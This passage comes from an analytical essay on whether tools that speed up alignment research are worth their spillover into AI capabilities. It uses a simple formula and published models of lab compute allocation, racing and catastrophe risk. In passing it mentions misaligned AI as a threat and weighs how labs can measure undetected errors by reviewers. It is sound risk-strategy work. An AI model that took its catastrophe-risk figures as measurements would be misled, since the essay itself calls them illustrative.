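Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration "might be unavoidable", so their position requires *c* to stay low but not to equal 1. It is less clear whether Demski's proposal passes, but it might if more coherent models made far fewer undetected errors, even with *c* as large as *a*.

Forethought describes the same trade-off in words and adds that some applications will probably be worth it however bad someone thinks faster AI progress is. The formula gives the same result when *a* is large enough, unless *s* is exactly 1. Forethought also says that a project might attract talented people who would otherwise have worked on core AI development, which could bring *c* below 1.

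OpenAI's plan for a general automated researcher is hard to place in the table. If such a system speeds up both fields equally, it is harmful under the formula for any *s* above zero. Someone who still supports the plan presumably thinks that it will speed up alignment more, or that rivals would make progress just as fast without OpenAI.

### Published models of the same trade-off

The closest published model is by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides a lab's computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, half of safety learning at the starting allocation needs only time, and the other half grows with the computing power spent on it. Gan's formula for the speed of safety learning has the same shape as (1 − s)a + s, with *s* at one half.

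In one version, safety work also advances capabilities, at a fifth the rate of direct capabilities research. Suppose the lab raises safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 14.5%, taking the difference from the share that serves customers. By Gan's formulas, safety learning becomes about 1.35 times as fast and AI development about 1.02 times as fast. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58.7%, which is only 0.6 percentage points higher than it would be if safety work didn't advance capabilities.

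This supports the view that a safety investment can still help despite modest spillover. But Gan assumes the spillover rate of one fifth, and the size of the spillover is what people disagree about. An agent that ran both kinds of experiment equally well would have a much higher rate. The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't a measurement. The central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

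*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) has a simple model with the opposite result. In the model, large organisations have the newest technology, small ones get it after a delay, and the worry is that small ones will use it for attacks. Faster science leaves attackers further behind. For example, if they lag by five years, defenders are about 10% ahead when technology improves by 2% a year and 22% ahead when it improves by 4%. A higher *c* is therefore good under the model's assumptions. Those assumptions fit a terrorist group with old tools much better than a misaligned AI, which might itself be the most advanced system in the world.

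### What the calculation leaves out

A lost month may also remove some danger. Gan distinguishes the risk of each advance in AI from the risk that accumulates while a model of a given ability is in use, and slower progress prolongs exposure to the second. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* lists engineered pandemics and great-power war as risks that might be unusually high in the years before superintelligence. Someone who worries mostly about those should count a lost month as less than a full month's loss.

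The formula gives a month of alignment work the same value whenever it happens, but early safety knowledge can protect every later model. In Gan's model without spillover, using the extra computing power for safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe to 52.1%, compared with 57.7% for a constant share that leaves customers equally well off. A year's head start may therefore be worth more now than later.

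The calculation also leaves out how much alignment work is needed. Greenblatt and Stastny think that keeping AI trustworthy as it improves could take almost no extra research or ten times as much as the capabilities work. An extra 3.6 months would be unnecessary in the first case and far too little in the second.

Competition could make *c* larger than a test inside one lab suggests. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three racing labs get from automated coding to AI that outperforms human scientists in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on research spending. When one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less. If a new tool sped up one lab, its rivals might likewise speed up in response.

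At the racing pace in that model, delay lowers the total danger, so losing a quarter of a month because of the small project would raise a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 75.5%. This estimate leaves out any benefit from better alignment research.

A lead can also be useful if the leader is willing to stop. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* suggests that a cautious coalition could advance until its AI was very productive, pause dangerous research at the right time, and use even a small lead to do a great deal of alignment work. The coalition would then partly choose when it reached the danger point, and some early acceleration might be worthwhile, but only if the coalition actually paused.

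Keeping a tool private lowers *c* outside the team, but it also lowers *a* because fewer alignment researchers can use it. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they reach foreign rivals, so Gan's result is a weak reason for an individual team to publish a risky technique.

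### What to check before spending

A lab can control *c* more directly than anyone else, because it decides which of its staff may use a tool. If *a* is 1.5, *c* has to stay below 1.35 at s = 0.3 and below 1.1 at s = 0.8. The lab should record how much of the tool's use goes to each kind of research and restrict access if capabilities teams take most of it. It should measure *a* on whole projects, including the time people spend checking results and waiting for chips. It can estimate undetected errors by planting known mistakes and counting how many of them reviewers miss.

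The lab should also check that a safety gain is not just a by-product of a better model. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of image classifiers, since more accurate ones also tend to be better at spotting unusual inputs. A research tool passes this check only if it improves alignment work by more than the model's general ability would predict.

A small funder can't measure the pace of the whole field, but it can try the same tool on a few alignment tasks and a few capabilities tasks before paying for a full version. If the gains are similar, the tool passes only when alignment researchers will use it much more than capabilities researchers. The funder should therefore ask for the names of alignment teams that have agreed to use it, and ask the labs whether they already have something equivalent. A funder that also pays for treaty or pause campaigns should use a high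 *s*.

Passing the test means only that the tool is better than doing nothing. At s = 0.3, the small project with a = 1.05 and c = 1.02 is worth about 0.18 months of the field's work. The eleven funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025, and 0.18 months at that rate costs roughly $8 million. That estimate excludes the labs' own spending, and a 5% gain across the field is a lot to expect from a small project. If the gain were 3%, the net benefit would be about 0.01 months, or less than $1 million, and an ordinary alignment grant could easily be a better use of the money.
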